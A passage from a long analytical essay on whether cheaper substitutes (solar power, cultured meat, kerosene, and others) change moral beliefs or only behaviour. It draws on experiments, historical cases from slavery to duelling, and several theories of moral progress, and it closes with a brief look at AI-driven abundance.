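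American states show a similar contrast. California has pursued clean power together with strict climate laws. Texas, where Republicans have governed for decades and mostly opposed such laws, produces more wind power than any other state because it has strong winds, plenty of land and a market that rewards cheap electricity. Wind farms may have made some Texans more favourable to renewable energy, but they have not led the state to adopt climate laws like California's. These comparisons are rough, since the places differ in many other ways, but they make it hard to infer people's beliefs from the kind of power plants they build.

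Countries can also add clean power without giving up coal. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that renewable generation will grow by more than 8 per cent in 2026. Renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2025, so this adds roughly 2.7 per cent to total supply. But demand is growing by 3.6 per cent, so other sources have to provide the rest.

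Recent fuel shortages have tested people's objections to coal by making it the cheaper option again. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that American power companies burned more coal in 2025 because gas was expensive. Early in 2026, war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, an important route for gas tankers, and several Asian and European countries also switched from gas to coal. As a result, the IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from electricity to rise by about 1 per cent this year.

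The return to coal shows that much of the earlier decline depended on prices, although a government facing a shortage may burn coal and still think it wrong, just as a person may break a promise in an emergency. People who think that burning coal wrongs those it harms have a reason to refuse it even when it is cheaper than solar power, but people who choose solar power only because it is cheap do not. The Germans who supported solar power when it was expensive are better evidence of that kind of belief than the many who buy it now.

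## Meat and its substitutes

Electricity from new solar farms already costs less than electricity from new coal plants, but meat grown from animal cells is still hard to buy at any price. Researchers can therefore study what people believe about farming before a cheap substitute arrives, which nobody did with whale oil or leaded petrol. The idea that moral views change after costs fall is still a prediction for meat, but some campaigners already base their strategy on it.

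### What advocates hope for

*The Promise of Lab-Grown Meat*, an essay by May and the philosopher Victor Kumar, predicts how cultured meat would change attitudes to factory farming. Most people think that abusing a pet should be a crime, but they accept similar treatment of farm animals because meat is tasty, nourishing and part of traditions they value. They justify this to themselves by playing down the animals' mental capacities or imagining that farms treat them well. If cultured meat tasted as good, the first people to adopt it would no longer need these excuses and would start to oppose factory farming. Their friends and families would then try it and go through the same change.

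May and Kumar's argument is the motivated-belief model in everyday language. They cite kerosene as a precedent, but it is a weak one, because the mass campaigns against whaling began about a century after kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps. They also concede that cultured meat may never be the cheaper choice, because farmers receive subsidies and do not pay for the environmental and public health damage they cause. In that case, they say, people must first come to believe that factory farming is seriously wrong. But then people would need to hold that belief before they bought cultured meat, which is supposed to create it. The argument can still work if a few convinced buyers are enough to start the process.

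The Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes substitutes for animal products, relies less on moral conviction. Its founder, Bruce Friedrich, used to campaign for farm animals. According to a column on the legal site Justia Verdict, he concluded that few people will change their diet for moral reasons, because the share of vegans has stayed about the same for years. The alternative is to offer substitutes that taste at least as good as animal products and cost no more. If this worked, people could change what they eat without changing their moral beliefs.

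### An experiment with meatballs

Freitas-Groff and colleagues tested whether news of a substitute changes moral beliefs. The polling firm YouGov recruited 6,000 Americans as a nationally representative sample. Participants reported what they ate and how strongly they agreed that eating vegetarian food is morally preferable to eating factory-farmed meat. A tenth of them then read about a conventional meatball, a tenth about a plant-based one, and the rest about one grown from animal cells. Participants who read about either substitute also read that it avoided the harm that farming does to animals, the environment and public health.

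Nearly all the participants then watched a 90-second undercover film of confined and mutilated pigs at a large farm that supplied Walmart, and answered the moral questions again. They also decided how much of a possible $20 bonus to give to a farm animal charity, and chose between different amounts of conventional and plant-based meat, knowing that some of them would receive vouchers for what they chose.

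People who had read about cultured meat agreed less that vegetarian food is morally preferable than people who had read about a conventional meatball, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. This is the opposite of what one would expect if substitutes made people more willing to face what farming does. For plant-based meat, the difference was 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Donations did not differ significantly between the groups.

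Nearly 40 per cent of participants said they were "not interested at all" in cultured meat, although most said they would eat it. The motivated-belief model could explain why a product that many people did not want had no effect, but in its simple form it cannot explain a negative effect.

### The effect of liking the product

Perhaps people who liked the idea of cultured meat did become more critical of farming. Comparing them with people who disliked it would not show whether this happened, because people who already worry about animals are probably more likely to welcome a substitute. Freitas-Groff and colleagues therefore changed how much people liked the product by showing negative comments to a random half of those who read about it. The comments came from participants in an earlier study, who had called cultured meat "disgusting" and "unnatural".

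The comments reduced liking by about 0.23 points on an index that sums the answers to two five-point questions, one on interest in the product and one on willingness to eat it. They also reduced the harm that people thought farming does to animals by about 0.06 points. If the comments affected this belief only by making people like cultured meat less, each one-point drop in liking would reduce perceived harm by about 0.06 ÷ 0.23, or 0.26 points. The paper's own estimate, which adjusts for other differences between participants, is 0.30.

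The table gives the main estimates. The two middle columns compare readers of each text with people who read about a conventional meatball. An asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect.

| Outcome | Reading about cultured meat | Reading about plant-based meat | Liking cultured meat one point more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that vegetarian food is morally preferable | −0.24* | −0.08 | +0.23 |
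| Believes that farming harms animals | −0.06 | −0.04 | +0.30* |
| Thinks this harm is important | −0.08 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Donation out of $20 | −$0.55 | −$0.27 | +$0.23 |
| Expects to eat less meat (ten-point scale) | −0.19 | −0.23 | +1.06* |
| Value placed on conventional meat relative to plant-based meat | +12% | +6% | −42%* |

People who liked cultured meat more saw more harm in farming and valued conventional meat less, as the model predicts. The evidence for an effect on moral judgement is weaker. The estimate is 0.23, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 0.5, so there may be no effect.

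The method also depends on the comments affecting people's acceptance of farmed meat only by changing how much they like cultured meat. Someone who reads that cultured meat is unnatural may start to think of farmed meat as natural, and so as more acceptable, whatever they think of cultured meat. Some of the apparent effect of liking would then come from the word "unnatural".

Freitas-Groff and colleagues also estimate how someone keen on cultured meat would respond to the news. The estimate suggests that this person would value conventional meat much less, but it is too imprecise to be informative about moral preference. It is also a long extrapolation, because the comments changed liking by less than a quarter of a point, and an enthusiast's liking would differ from the average participant's by much more than that.

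### Why did concern fall?

Freitas-Groff and colleagues think backlash is the most likely explanation. People may have understood the news to mean that cultured meat would replace the meat they enjoy, and so defended that meat more strongly. Plant-based meat is less threatening because it is familiar and people can see that it hasn't replaced conventional meat in shops.

The ordinary motivated-belief model offers a rival explanation. If people expect cultured meat to replace plant-based foods, they may expect to eat more meat in future, which gives them more motive to believe that meat is harmless. However, participants who read about cultured meat also valued conventional meat more highly relative to plant-based meat, which backlash explains more easily. That result was only borderline significant, so it is weak evidence for backlash.

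Participants could also pay to avoid the film about the pig farm, and on average they were willing to give up roughly $9 of a possible $20. Those who had read the negative comments offered about 50 cents less. The researchers suggest that these people felt more secure in their views and had less to fear from the film. The motivated-belief model would more naturally predict the opposite, because people who expect to keep eating farmed meat gain more from not knowing how farms produce it.

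Complacency might also explain the fall in concern. People who hear that scientists are about to solve a problem may see less need to condemn it or do anything about it. Harris (2020) raises this possibility in *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*. Harris had 1,502 American adults each read one of four short articles, on cultured meat, plant-based products that closely imitate meat, simpler plant-based foods, or the use of mobile phone data to prevent traffic jams.

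Reading about either close imitation lowered opposition to animal farming by an average of 0.17 points on a five-point scale, but reading about simpler plant foods made no difference. The scale mostly measured support for bans on animal farming, factory farming and slaughterhouses, and willingness to join a protest. The articles had no significant effect on how much mental life people attributed to animals, or on how far they thought belonging to another species justifies worse treatment. This suggests that participants saw less need for political action but did not think less of animals.

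Something similar may have happened in the meatball experiment, where beliefs about harm to animals hardly changed. The wording of the moral question may also have contributed to the result. People who have just learned of a new way to avoid factory farming may be less inclined to single out vegetarian food as the better choice, even if they have not become more accepting of factory farms.

Freitas-Groff and colleagues have so far released their study only as a preprint, but the result does not appear to be due to chance. They found a similar pattern in further experiments with 5,175 online workers. When they questioned the main sample again a month later, 81 per cent replied, and the effects on moral beliefs had largely lasted.

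### The foie gras exception

Another experiment found the opposite. Espinosa and Treich (2023), in *Eliciting Non-hypothetical Willingness-to-pay for Novel Products*, showed 158 French students a producer's advertising for a cultured version of foie gras, a delicacy made from the livers of force-fed ducks and geese. Afterwards, the students agreed less with common justifications for eating meat.

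The students also made offers for the product, although it was not on sale. The researchers told them that it might arrive three weeks later and that they would pay only if it did, which gave them good reason to state the highest price they would really pay. The average offer was fairly low, at about €3 per 100 grams, but fewer than a fifth of the students rejected the product at every price.

Several things might explain why these students reacted so differently from the Americans. Many people already have doubts about force-feeding, whereas most see nothing wrong with an ordinary meatball. Foie gras is also an occasional luxury. About 40 per cent of French households bought it in 2020, and those households ate an average of about 500 grams that year. A substitute for something people eat so rarely threatens their way of life less, and so gives less cause for backlash. The students were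 also younger than the average American adult and had seen advertising instead of other people's complaints.

Neither experiment tests the model's main prediction, because participants could not switch to a cheap, tasty substitute and keep eating it for a while. The experiments show how people respond to news that such a product may be coming. Those responses still matter, because a hostile public can delay the product or keep it out of shops.

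### Food animals and their minds

There is better evidence that people think differently about an animal when they see it as food. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated two earlier studies with 959 American meat-eaters. In the first, participants rated the mental capacities of animals and said whether they would eat them. The more mental life people attributed to an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (correlation −0.45). This might mean people deny the minds of animals they like to eat, or that they avoid eating animals they consider intelligent.

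The other study separates these possibilities. Participants saw a picture of a cow and a picture of a lamb. They read that one animal would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets, and that the other would move to a new field to graze. The researchers assigned these fates at random. Participants then rated both animals on 15 capacities, including pain, joy and planning. They rated the animal destined for slaughter 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference is small, and somewhat less than the 0.40 in the original study, but it is clearly not due to chance.

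If people attribute less mental life to an animal when they expect it to be slaughtered, they might attribute slightly more to cows once nobody ate them. But the participants still ate meat and knew it, so the experiment changed how they classified the animal, not how much they depended on it. In Harris's study, reading about a substitute did not make people attribute more mental life to animals.

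### Would people switch at the same price?

All of this matters for the cost-first account only if people would switch to a good substitute. Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* concludes that, contrary to a common assumption, most people today would still eat mainly animal meat even if plant-based meat were as cheap, tasty and convenient. Jacob Peacock, who wrote the report, published a revised version in the journal *Appetite* in January 2026, with the same overall conclusion.

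Advocates often cite surveys in which Americans rank the reasons for their food choices. Rethink Priorities points out that nutrition or health ranked above convenience in all the surveys advocates cite most, so price, taste and convenience were never the top three reasons. The surveys also asked about only a handful of reasons, and people may not know what drives their choices.

Estimates from sales figures are inconsistent, though they should be more reliable. Economists measure substitution by the cross-price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales of one product when the price of another rises by 1 per cent. It is positive if buyers treat the products as substitutes. Zhao and colleagues (2022) estimated it at −0.003 for plant-based meat and beef in American shops, and Tonsor and Bina (2023) at 0.01. A 10 per cent cut in the price of plant-based meat would raise beef sales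 by 0.03 per cent on the first estimate and reduce them by 0.1 per cent on the second. The two studies also disagree about pork and chicken.

These tiny numbers are weaker evidence against substitution than they seem, because plant-based meat has such a small share of the market. Suppose that shops sell one kilogram of it for every hundred kilograms of beef, and that a 10 per cent price cut raises its sales by 20 per cent. Even with perfect substitution, where every extra kilogram replaces a kilogram of beef, beef sales would fall by only 0.2 per cent. The studies show that small price cuts will not greatly reduce meat sales, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the substitute became far cheaper than meat.

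Taste tests suggest that quality is no longer the main obstacle for at least some meat substitutes, although people can like a product best in a tasting without changing what they usually buy. In one experiment that Rethink Priorities describes, 175 Americans tasted two plant-based burgers, a mixture of beef and mushroom, and pure beef. They liked the plant-based Impossible Burger best, whether or not they knew what it was. But 102 French participants strongly preferred an animal sausage to a plant-based one, though the packaging narrowed the gap a little.

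The Justia Verdict column offers an explanation for this. Its author knows a devoted meat-eater who thinks a brand of vegan chicken tastes better than chicken but still eats chicken. People may value the thought of eating a real animal, much as a collector wants the real *Mona Lisa* and not a perfect copy. If so, a product with the same flavour is still not a full substitute, and people who switch to it give up something that no improvement in the recipe can replace.

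The evidence counts against the claim that matching meat on price and taste would be enough to make most people switch. It does not contradict the weaker claim that most people will not switch without that, and perhaps few advocates believe more than this. The stronger claim is only about what people eat, so if it is false, lower cost alone is even less likely to change their moral beliefs.

### Bans on a product that few can buy

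Cultured meat has not yet had the chance to compete with conventional meat. Winston Churchill predicted it 95 years ago, but the first cultured burger appeared only in 2013 and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to make. In December 2020 a restaurant in Singapore became the first to sell cultured meat to the public, serving chicken to about 40 customers at $23 each. American regulators allowed sales in 2023. A conventional burger can cost less than a dollar in some places.

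Investors expected faster progress. Flynn (2026) recalls in the Food Safety News column *Sunday Edition* that companies developing cultured meat and seafood raised more than $2.5 billion between 2021 and 2023. In November 2026, FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) still listed safety, halal rules and consumer trust as obstacles to wide adoption.

Some governments have banned cell-cultured meat before it could become cheap. According to May and Kumar, Italy became the first country to do so in 2023, and Florida and Alabama followed in 2024. Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas passed similar measures in 2025. Opponents challenged Florida's law, arguing that federal meat inspection rules override it, but a federal appeals court upheld the ban, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). The ruling is likely to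 encourage other states.

Other laws regulate only how producers label the product. On 19 June 2026, Arizona's governor signed a law requiring packages to state that the meat came from cultivated cells and not from slaughtered livestock (Giddens, 2026, *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*). A bill in the US Congress would require the words "cell-cultured" or "lab-grown". Such labels give buyers accurate information, but they may also make the product less appealing, and the meatball experiment suggests that a less appealing substitute does less to change people's beliefs about farming.

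Cultivated meat had taken almost no sales from livestock producers when the bans were passed, so lost sales can hardly explain them. Livestock lobbyists have supported the bans, and some legislators seem to be defending a way of life. One in Florida called the product "Frankenstein meat". Like the master sweeps who tried to discredit the chimney-cleaning machine, these opponents are acting on the harm they expect a substitute to do them. A ban also raises the cost of acting morally, because it removes an option that might otherwise have become cheap and discourages the investment that would make it cheaper.

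The meat industry is divided, however. Tyson Foods and JBS, two of the largest meat companies, have invested in cultured meat. They could sell it alongside ordinary meat, much as large refiners could sell both leaded and unleaded petrol. Cattle ranchers have no such replacement to sell. Yet *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading* (Scott-Reid, 2025) reports that even some ranchers have spoken out against the bans.

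### Ending the harm without learning from it

Suppose cultured meat becomes cheap and legal everywhere, and factory farms close. Bramble (2017), in *Lab-grown meat could let humanity ignore a serious moral failing*, argues that something would still be missing, because most people would have switched for themselves and not for the animals: the new meat was cheaper, or better for their health or the environment.

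Bramble's argument concerns consequences and does not depend on the view, held by some philosophers, that acting for the right reasons matters in itself. Whatever allows people to ignore the suffering of billions of animals would remain after the change. Bramble suggests that this may be a lack of curiosity about what other beings experience, or a readiness to silence doubts and accept the excuses that respected people offer. The same traits can spoil personal relationships and lead people to neglect other groups in need or follow unscrupulous leaders. Bramble makes the same point about cheap clean energy, which could halt climate change but leave people as careless about future generations as before.

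Bramble still thinks we should probably embrace cultured meat, because the harm to animals is enormous, moral argument seems unlikely to end it, and the benefit to animals probably outweighs the risk. The objection is therefore a warning that a cheap substitute would leave people's indifference to animals in place. Bramble also assumes, without testing it, that people who overcame this indifference would become less indifferent to other victims.

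Some animal advocates take the worry further, arguing that cultured meat could lead to lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become so hard to change that they last for a very long time. In their scenario, farming animals for food first becomes unprofitable. Governments then ban it when hardly anyone objects, and people mistake the ban for a moral achievement. Campaigners lose their most visible cause and turn to other things. People still believe that humans may use animals in any profitable way, and this belief shapes what happens when someone finds a new profitable use for animals that has no cheap substitute. The advocates cite working horses, which cars replaced so quickly that campaigners for better treatment of horses had little time to change anyone's mind.

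The scenario is plausible in parts, but it does not establish lock-in. If factory farming ended for other reasons, society would lose the chance to end it for moral ones, but attitudes to animals might still improve later. The replacement of horses shows that a practice can disappear without people learning anything from it, but it did not prevent later campaigns for other animals.

Critics of the argument reply that beliefs should change more easily once nobody has a stake in the old ones. People who have given up meat for their health or to save money no longer need to defend eating it. They may be more open to the moral case, and some may come to believe that they gave it up partly for the animals' sake. The motivated-belief model again predicts this, and the whaling ban offers some support, because most of the countries that voted for it had little or no whaling left. But lacking a stake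 only makes people easier to persuade. Somebody still has to make the moral case, so the advocates' fear that campaigners would move on deserves to be taken seriously.

Delaying the substitute to give moral argument more time would cause great and certain harm for a speculative benefit to others in the future. At the current rate, more than 70 billion animals would die in each year of delay. Many people would also think it unjust to let animals suffer so that humans can learn a lesson.

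One proposed compromise is to develop substitutes as fast as possible, then campaign hard for new laws once they have replaced 70 or 80 per cent of farmed meat. By then, most voters would lose little from a ban. An earlier attempt might provoke organised resistance, as the prospect of cultured meat already has. But a large minority would still eat farmed meat and have something to give up, so their votes would be better evidence of moral belief than a ban passed after the last factory farm had closed.

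## What the cases share and where they differ

Some campaigners want cheap substitutes to replace most farmed meat before they press for new laws, so they expect practice to change before law. Among the older cases, only whaling came close to that order, and the worldwide whale catch rose enormously between the two changes. In the table below, "belief" means moral belief, and learning that a chemical is dangerous counts as knowledge.

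| Case | What became cheaper, and when | For whom | What changed, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade and slavery | Nothing before the ban of 1807; compensation reduced the loss from 1833 | Slave owners | Belief, law, practice |
| Slavery in the American South | Doing without slavery in older counties, as cotton moved west, 1810–60 | White residents of those counties | Local practice and votes together; law only through war; belief slowly |
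| Serfdom in Prussia | Freeing workers on estates with mills, early 1800s | Landowners with costly equipment | Law, then practice over decades; belief unknown |
| Whaling | Lamp fuel from the 1860s; giving up the hunt from the 1960s, when whales were scarce | Lamp users; whaling countries | Practice, belief, law |
| Premarital sex | Avoiding pregnancy, from the 1930s | Unmarried couples | Practice, then belief, with law alongside |
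| CFCs | Other sprays in the 1970s; other refrigerants after 1987 | Shoppers; manufacturers | Knowledge, use of sprays, law, remaining practice |
| Leaded petrol | Running a car without lead, by the 1980s | Motorists, but not refiners | Knowledge, law, practice |
| Coal power | Solar and wind power, mostly since 2010 | Builders of new power plants | Subsidies, then practice in part; belief divided |
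| Meat | Nothing yet that most buyers accept | Nobody so far | Belief in a minority; practice has moved the other way |

### Unused substitutes and unpaid costs

A substitute can exist for decades before many people use it. Chemists knew of lead-free fuels and of refrigerants with less chlorine long before most companies switched, and in both cases it took a law, or the threat of one, to make them switch. Buyers took up kerosene and latex condoms without legal pressure because these products served the buyers' own purposes better.

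Who would lose money also matters a great deal. Most of the votes to end whaling came from countries with little or no whaling left. Master sweeps, southern planters and the makers of lead additives all fought to protect their incomes. The Sheffield cutlers, who acted against their own financial interest, are the most striking exception. Resistance weakened when somebody compensated the owners, or when companies could sell the replacement themselves, as DuPont and the large oil refiners could.

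Even if most people condemn a practice in a poll, we can infer little about what they would do if ending it meant giving something up themselves. Their condemnation can still change the law, since people with nothing to lose may outvote those with a stake in the practice, as they did over whaling.

### Energy and hierarchy

The cost-first account deals with one practice at a time. The historian Ian Morris applies a related idea to whole ways of life in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Morris argues that each way of obtaining energy rewards certain values. Societies with unsuitable values lose out to their neighbours or copy them, so "each age gets the thought it needs". Foragers move constantly and own little, so groups that value equality do best, even if they are fairly tolerant of violence. Farming needs many workers and a complex division of labour, which favours hierarchy and a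 more peaceful population. Fossil fuels favour equality again, and even less violence.

Morris told Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, that energy does not determine what kind of society people have, but that energy flows "set up the costs and benefits of any decision you make". These are mostly what a society loses by having values that make it less productive, which may differ from what a person gives up by acting well. Wiblin objected that this pressure seems weaker today, since Australia could bar women from paid work and become poorer without anyone invading it. Morris disagreed, and accepted Wiblin's suggestion that most people eventually change their minds when they see how much comfort and national strength they are losing because of their values. Morris also conceded that there is "a lot of room still to argue" about whether the link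 is causal.

Critics have concentrated on the exceptions. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports the classicist Richard Seaford's argument that ancient Athens is more than a minor qualification to the model of a farming society. Morris answers that trading cities such as Athens gained extra energy through commerce and so developed modern values early. But Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, objects that it is unclear how importing spices or salt cod makes anyone more egalitarian. A simpler explanation is that commerce rewards individual initiative and lets people rise in society. Ranalli also rejects Morris's claim that slavery was "functionally necessary" in farming societies, since many did without it.

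Pitetti makes the most damaging objection to Morris here. Morris describes going to Kenya as a student with egalitarian principles, finding daily life unmanageable and hiring local women to cook and carry water. Morris took this to show that a farming society calls for farming values. Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same fossil-fuel economy but occupy different places in it. Cotton tied Britain and the American South together just as closely in the 1830s, when Britain abolished slavery in its colonies and southern politicians began to praise it. Morris may be right about changes over thousands of years, but a theory on that scale cannot explain why Britain and the South moved in opposite directions on slavery within a decade while sharing the same trade.

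Hopster and colleagues discuss a narrower claim of the same type that has better evidence. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare, so men did most of the fieldwork where people farmed with ploughs, while women and men shared it more evenly where people used hoes. The economists Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that cultures that traditionally used the plough have less equal gender norms today, and fewer women in paid work, in parliament and among firm owners. The effect is small, but it remains after they allow for income, religion, family structure and many other factors.

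The norm linked to the plough began where ploughing made farming more productive, which seems to fit the cost-first account, but it has partly survived in modern cities, where hardly anyone ploughs. Hopster and colleagues suggest that early advantages gave men more power and gave rise to customs, such as dowries, that kept the pattern going. A belief's cost today may explain less than its cost when people first adopted it, as with racial attitudes in the old cotton counties.

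### Security and concern for outsiders

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel put more weight on how safe people feel. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they argue that people who grow up unsure of their survival tend to value order and conformity, while those who grow up taking survival for granted care more about free choice, tolerance and self-expression. Their evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has covered dozens of countries since the early 1980s. Because they think people form their basic values mainly in youth, they expect a society's values to change gradually, as more secure generations replace less secure ones.

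This theory would explain why tolerance of premarital sex and of gay relationships grew together, although contraception made only premarital sex safer. It fits the speed of the change less well, since many American adults must have changed their minds about premarital sex between 1968 and 1983. It also explains little about British abolition, since the hundreds of thousands who signed petitions in 1791–92 lived with far more insecurity than most people in rich countries do now.

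Inglehart and Welzel argue that self-expression values help bring about democracy. Their critics have mostly questioned the direction of cause and effect. Dahlum and Knutsen, in *Democracy by Demand?* (2017), found no support for the claim but found signs that living in a democracy strengthens those values. If so, laws and institutions can change before beliefs do, for reasons unrelated to the price of any substitute.

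In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell also think security matters, but they focus on how far moral concern extends to outsiders. They call such concern a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the term strange but thought the point probably right. Buchanan and Powell think evolution gave everyone a capacity for hostility to outsiders, which signs of danger switch on, much as some water fleas grow armour only where there are predators. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, stress that conditions need only seem threatening for moral concern to narrow. A politician who persuades people that they are in danger can therefore undo moral gains even if nothing has become scarcer.

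The South after Nat Turner's revolt fits this well. White southerners were richer than ever, but they were frightened, and support for emancipation collapsed. If wealth simply made people more generous, that should not have happened. But people who hold others by force have good reason to fear them, so the threat may have been a consequence of exclusion as much as a cause.

Sauer objects that if Buchanan and Powell are right, concern for outsiders is least realistic in the harsh conditions where outsiders need it most. That would be unwelcome, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false. A more serious problem is that favourable conditions allow concern to spread without ensuring that it does. People in the richest and safest societies in history eat more meat than their ancestors did, so something else has to explain which outsiders benefit and when.

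Buchanan and Powell also distinguish between morally better outcomes and moral progress in the full sense, which requires people to use or improve their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and sympathy. Killings in Europe fell about fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. If this began only because kings punished murder and markets rewarded peaceful dealing, the outcome was morally better but was not moral progress in the full sense. By the same standard, the decline of American whaling after kerosene was only an improvement, while British abolition was progress. They add that such improvements may create the conditions for moral progress. For example, many Europeans now refrain from killing because they think it wrong, even if their ancestors first did so for other reasons.

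### Learning from the people who were wronged

None of these theories gives victims much of a role in moral change, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives them the central one. Tam explains in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Anderson thinks power over other people distorts moral judgement even in those who mean well. For example, the French philosopher Condorcet opposed slavery but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly, even though he knew about the masters' cruelty.

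Anderson thinks better arguments could not correct this, because Condorcet already accepted the right principle. The powerful listen only when the people they have wronged resist in ways they cannot ignore, through escape, strikes, rebellion or service in war. By organising and fighting, these people also show that they can run their own lives.

Learning continued after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the systems of paid work that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments whose meaning freed people and their former masters disputed. White observers saw falling plantation output as proof that freed people were unfit for freedom. But many freed people were growing food for their own families, resting, and refusing to work under a master's orders. Some of what Britain counted as the cost of abolition was therefore a benefit to the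 people it had freed.

Tam objects that Anderson's account does not fit the British campaign against the slave trade. The campaign's founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters were mostly white Britons, and enslaved people in the colonies did not take part directly or as equals. Tam also argues that Britons did not need to learn that slavery was wrong, because many already thought so. They went along with it because their society expected them to. Abolitionists succeeded by appealing to national honour, which led Britons to feel a shared shame about a trade they had taken for granted.

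This objection is stronger for 1807 than for 1833, since the Jamaican rebellion of 1831 helped to bring about emancipation. But Turner's revolt in the same year had the opposite effect in Virginia. This may be because most British voters owned no slaves and could be appalled by the planters' reprisals at little loss to themselves, whereas slaveholders governed Virginia. Resistance also lowers the relative cost of reform, even if nobody in power has learned anything, because a colony that needs troops to put down rebellions is a less attractive possession.

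Animals and future generations are the clearest counterexamples to a general version of Anderson's theory, in which victims must take part as equals before the powerful can learn. Whales took no part in the campaign for the whaling moratorium, and many laws protect animals for their own sake.

### When technology changes what an act means

Hopster and colleagues make the most cautious general claim about technology. They deny that it determines moral change but say it can contribute by opening up new options, changing an action's costs or benefits, unsettling an established norm, or creating conditions in which some norms survive better than others. Their account of duelling shows how an established norm can break down without any new moral argument.

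Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols ruined duelling for aristocrats, who had valued it as a mark of rank, by opening it to other classes. Gentlemen had fought with swords, which took years of training. During the eighteenth century they changed to pistols, which almost anyone could fire, so merchants and tradesmen began to fight duels too. By the middle of the nineteenth century duelling had become ridiculous. On this account, the custom did not decline because better pistols made it too dangerous. Pistols were so inaccurate that fewer duellists died, and duellists even discouraged rifled barrels and sights, which would have improved their aim.

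The historian Robert Shoemaker, on whose research they rely, does not accept this explanation. In his London records, the great majority of duellists were still gentlemen in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, although the share of others had risen. Shoemaker thinks ideas of honour became gentler, and that men could defend their reputations in court or in the newspapers. A court case or a letter to the press is also a substitute for a duel, though not a technological one.

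If the pistol did contribute, it reduced the status a man gained by fighting, and so reduced what he lost by refusing. That counts as a lower cost of acting morally. But nobody invented the pistol to replace anything immoral, and no one could have predicted its effect by comparing prices. Hopster and colleagues give a good list of possible mechanisms, but we can't tell from it which will operate in a new case, or how strongly.

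### How the choice of cases misleads

Scholars find their examples in ways that make theories of this kind look better supported than they are. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge that they picked cases in which technology initially seemed to have played a noteworthy part. Most of the practices in the table attract attention because people gave them up or severely restricted them. British abolition is even more unusual. In an interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, 80,000 Hours describes the movement that began in Britain as the only successful and lasting one against slavery in human history. A fair test would include the many societies that had slavery but where no such movement arose.

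An invented example shows how studying only the practices that ended can mislead. Suppose that people have morally contested 100 practices. Cheap substitutes appeared for 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 ended. Of the 60 without a substitute, 3 ended. Practices with a cheap substitute were therefore five times as likely to end, 25 per cent against 5 per cent, but 30 of the 40 still continued. A historian who studies only the 13 practices that ended will find a cheap substitute in 10 cases and may conclude that substitutes decide whether a practice ends. The historian cannot calculate either percentage without also studying the practices that continued.

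Historians usually measure the costs of acting morally after the event, but planters, abolitionists and DuPont's managers could only forecast them, and legislators had to rely on such forecasts. A cost that looks small in hindsight may have looked enormous to the people who voted, and it may have become small only because of how they voted.

The cost-first account also needs cases in which the cost fell for reasons unconnected with the moral cause. This rules out the pill, the new refrigerants and cheap solar panels, which campaigners or governments helped to produce. Kerosene, the westward movement of cotton and the Prussian mills qualify, but they are weak evidence of a change in moral belief. Kerosene seems to have changed few minds about whales for a century, nobody has shown that the Prussian landowners came to think serfdom wrong, and southern votes may have followed wages and patronage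 rather than moral belief. The remaining case is latex condoms, which manufacturers improved largely for profit, well before most Americans approved of premarital sex, though shame still affected who used them. Several cases support the claim that falling costs change practice, but the claim that they change moral belief depends heavily on the condom case.

### What would count against each account

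The conviction-first account would be weakened if people often came to condemn a practice after giving it up became cheaper for unrelated reasons, with nobody having campaigned against it. The cost-first account has difficulty explaining why people make expensive sacrifices when they have no substitute, as American Quakers did.

In 1776 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia told local meetings to expel members who refused to free their slaves. Owners who complied lost valuable property, and the meeting offered them no compensation. The threat of expulsion did penalize owners who kept their slaves, but it existed only because other Quakers had become convinced that slavery was a sin and had spent decades persuading their meetings.

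Like the scandiscope, stunning animals before slaughter was a cheap option that people ignored. In 1904 a committee of the British Admiralty recommended that slaughterhouses stun every animal before bleeding it. Suitable devices were already available and cost little to use. Parliament did not make stunning compulsory in England and Wales until 1933, and then with exceptions.

Nobody can test the cost-first account if it counts hidden costs without measuring them separately. A defender could use such costs to explain away both examples, since the Quakers might have valued their standing in the community above their property, and slaughtermen might have disliked changing their routine more than anyone realised. The same problem arises with the Dissenters' fear of divine punishment.

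## Would abundance from AI make people act better?

The money people give up to act morally is easier to measure than the status or habits they give up, and technology can usually do more to reduce it. AI might lower the cost of acting morally by making substitutes cheap and by making people so rich that they barely notice what they give up, though neither would reduce every kind of sacrifice.

### Which sacrifices AI could remove

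AI could help most where acting morally is expensive because nobody knows how to make the alternative cheaply. Cultured meat producers, for example, still need cheaper ways to grow animal cells. Better designs and automated construction could make clean power so cheap that replacing even an existing coal plant saves money. Robots could do the work that kills miners and deep-sea fishermen, and governments could then ban people from doing it while keeping the supply of metal and fish.

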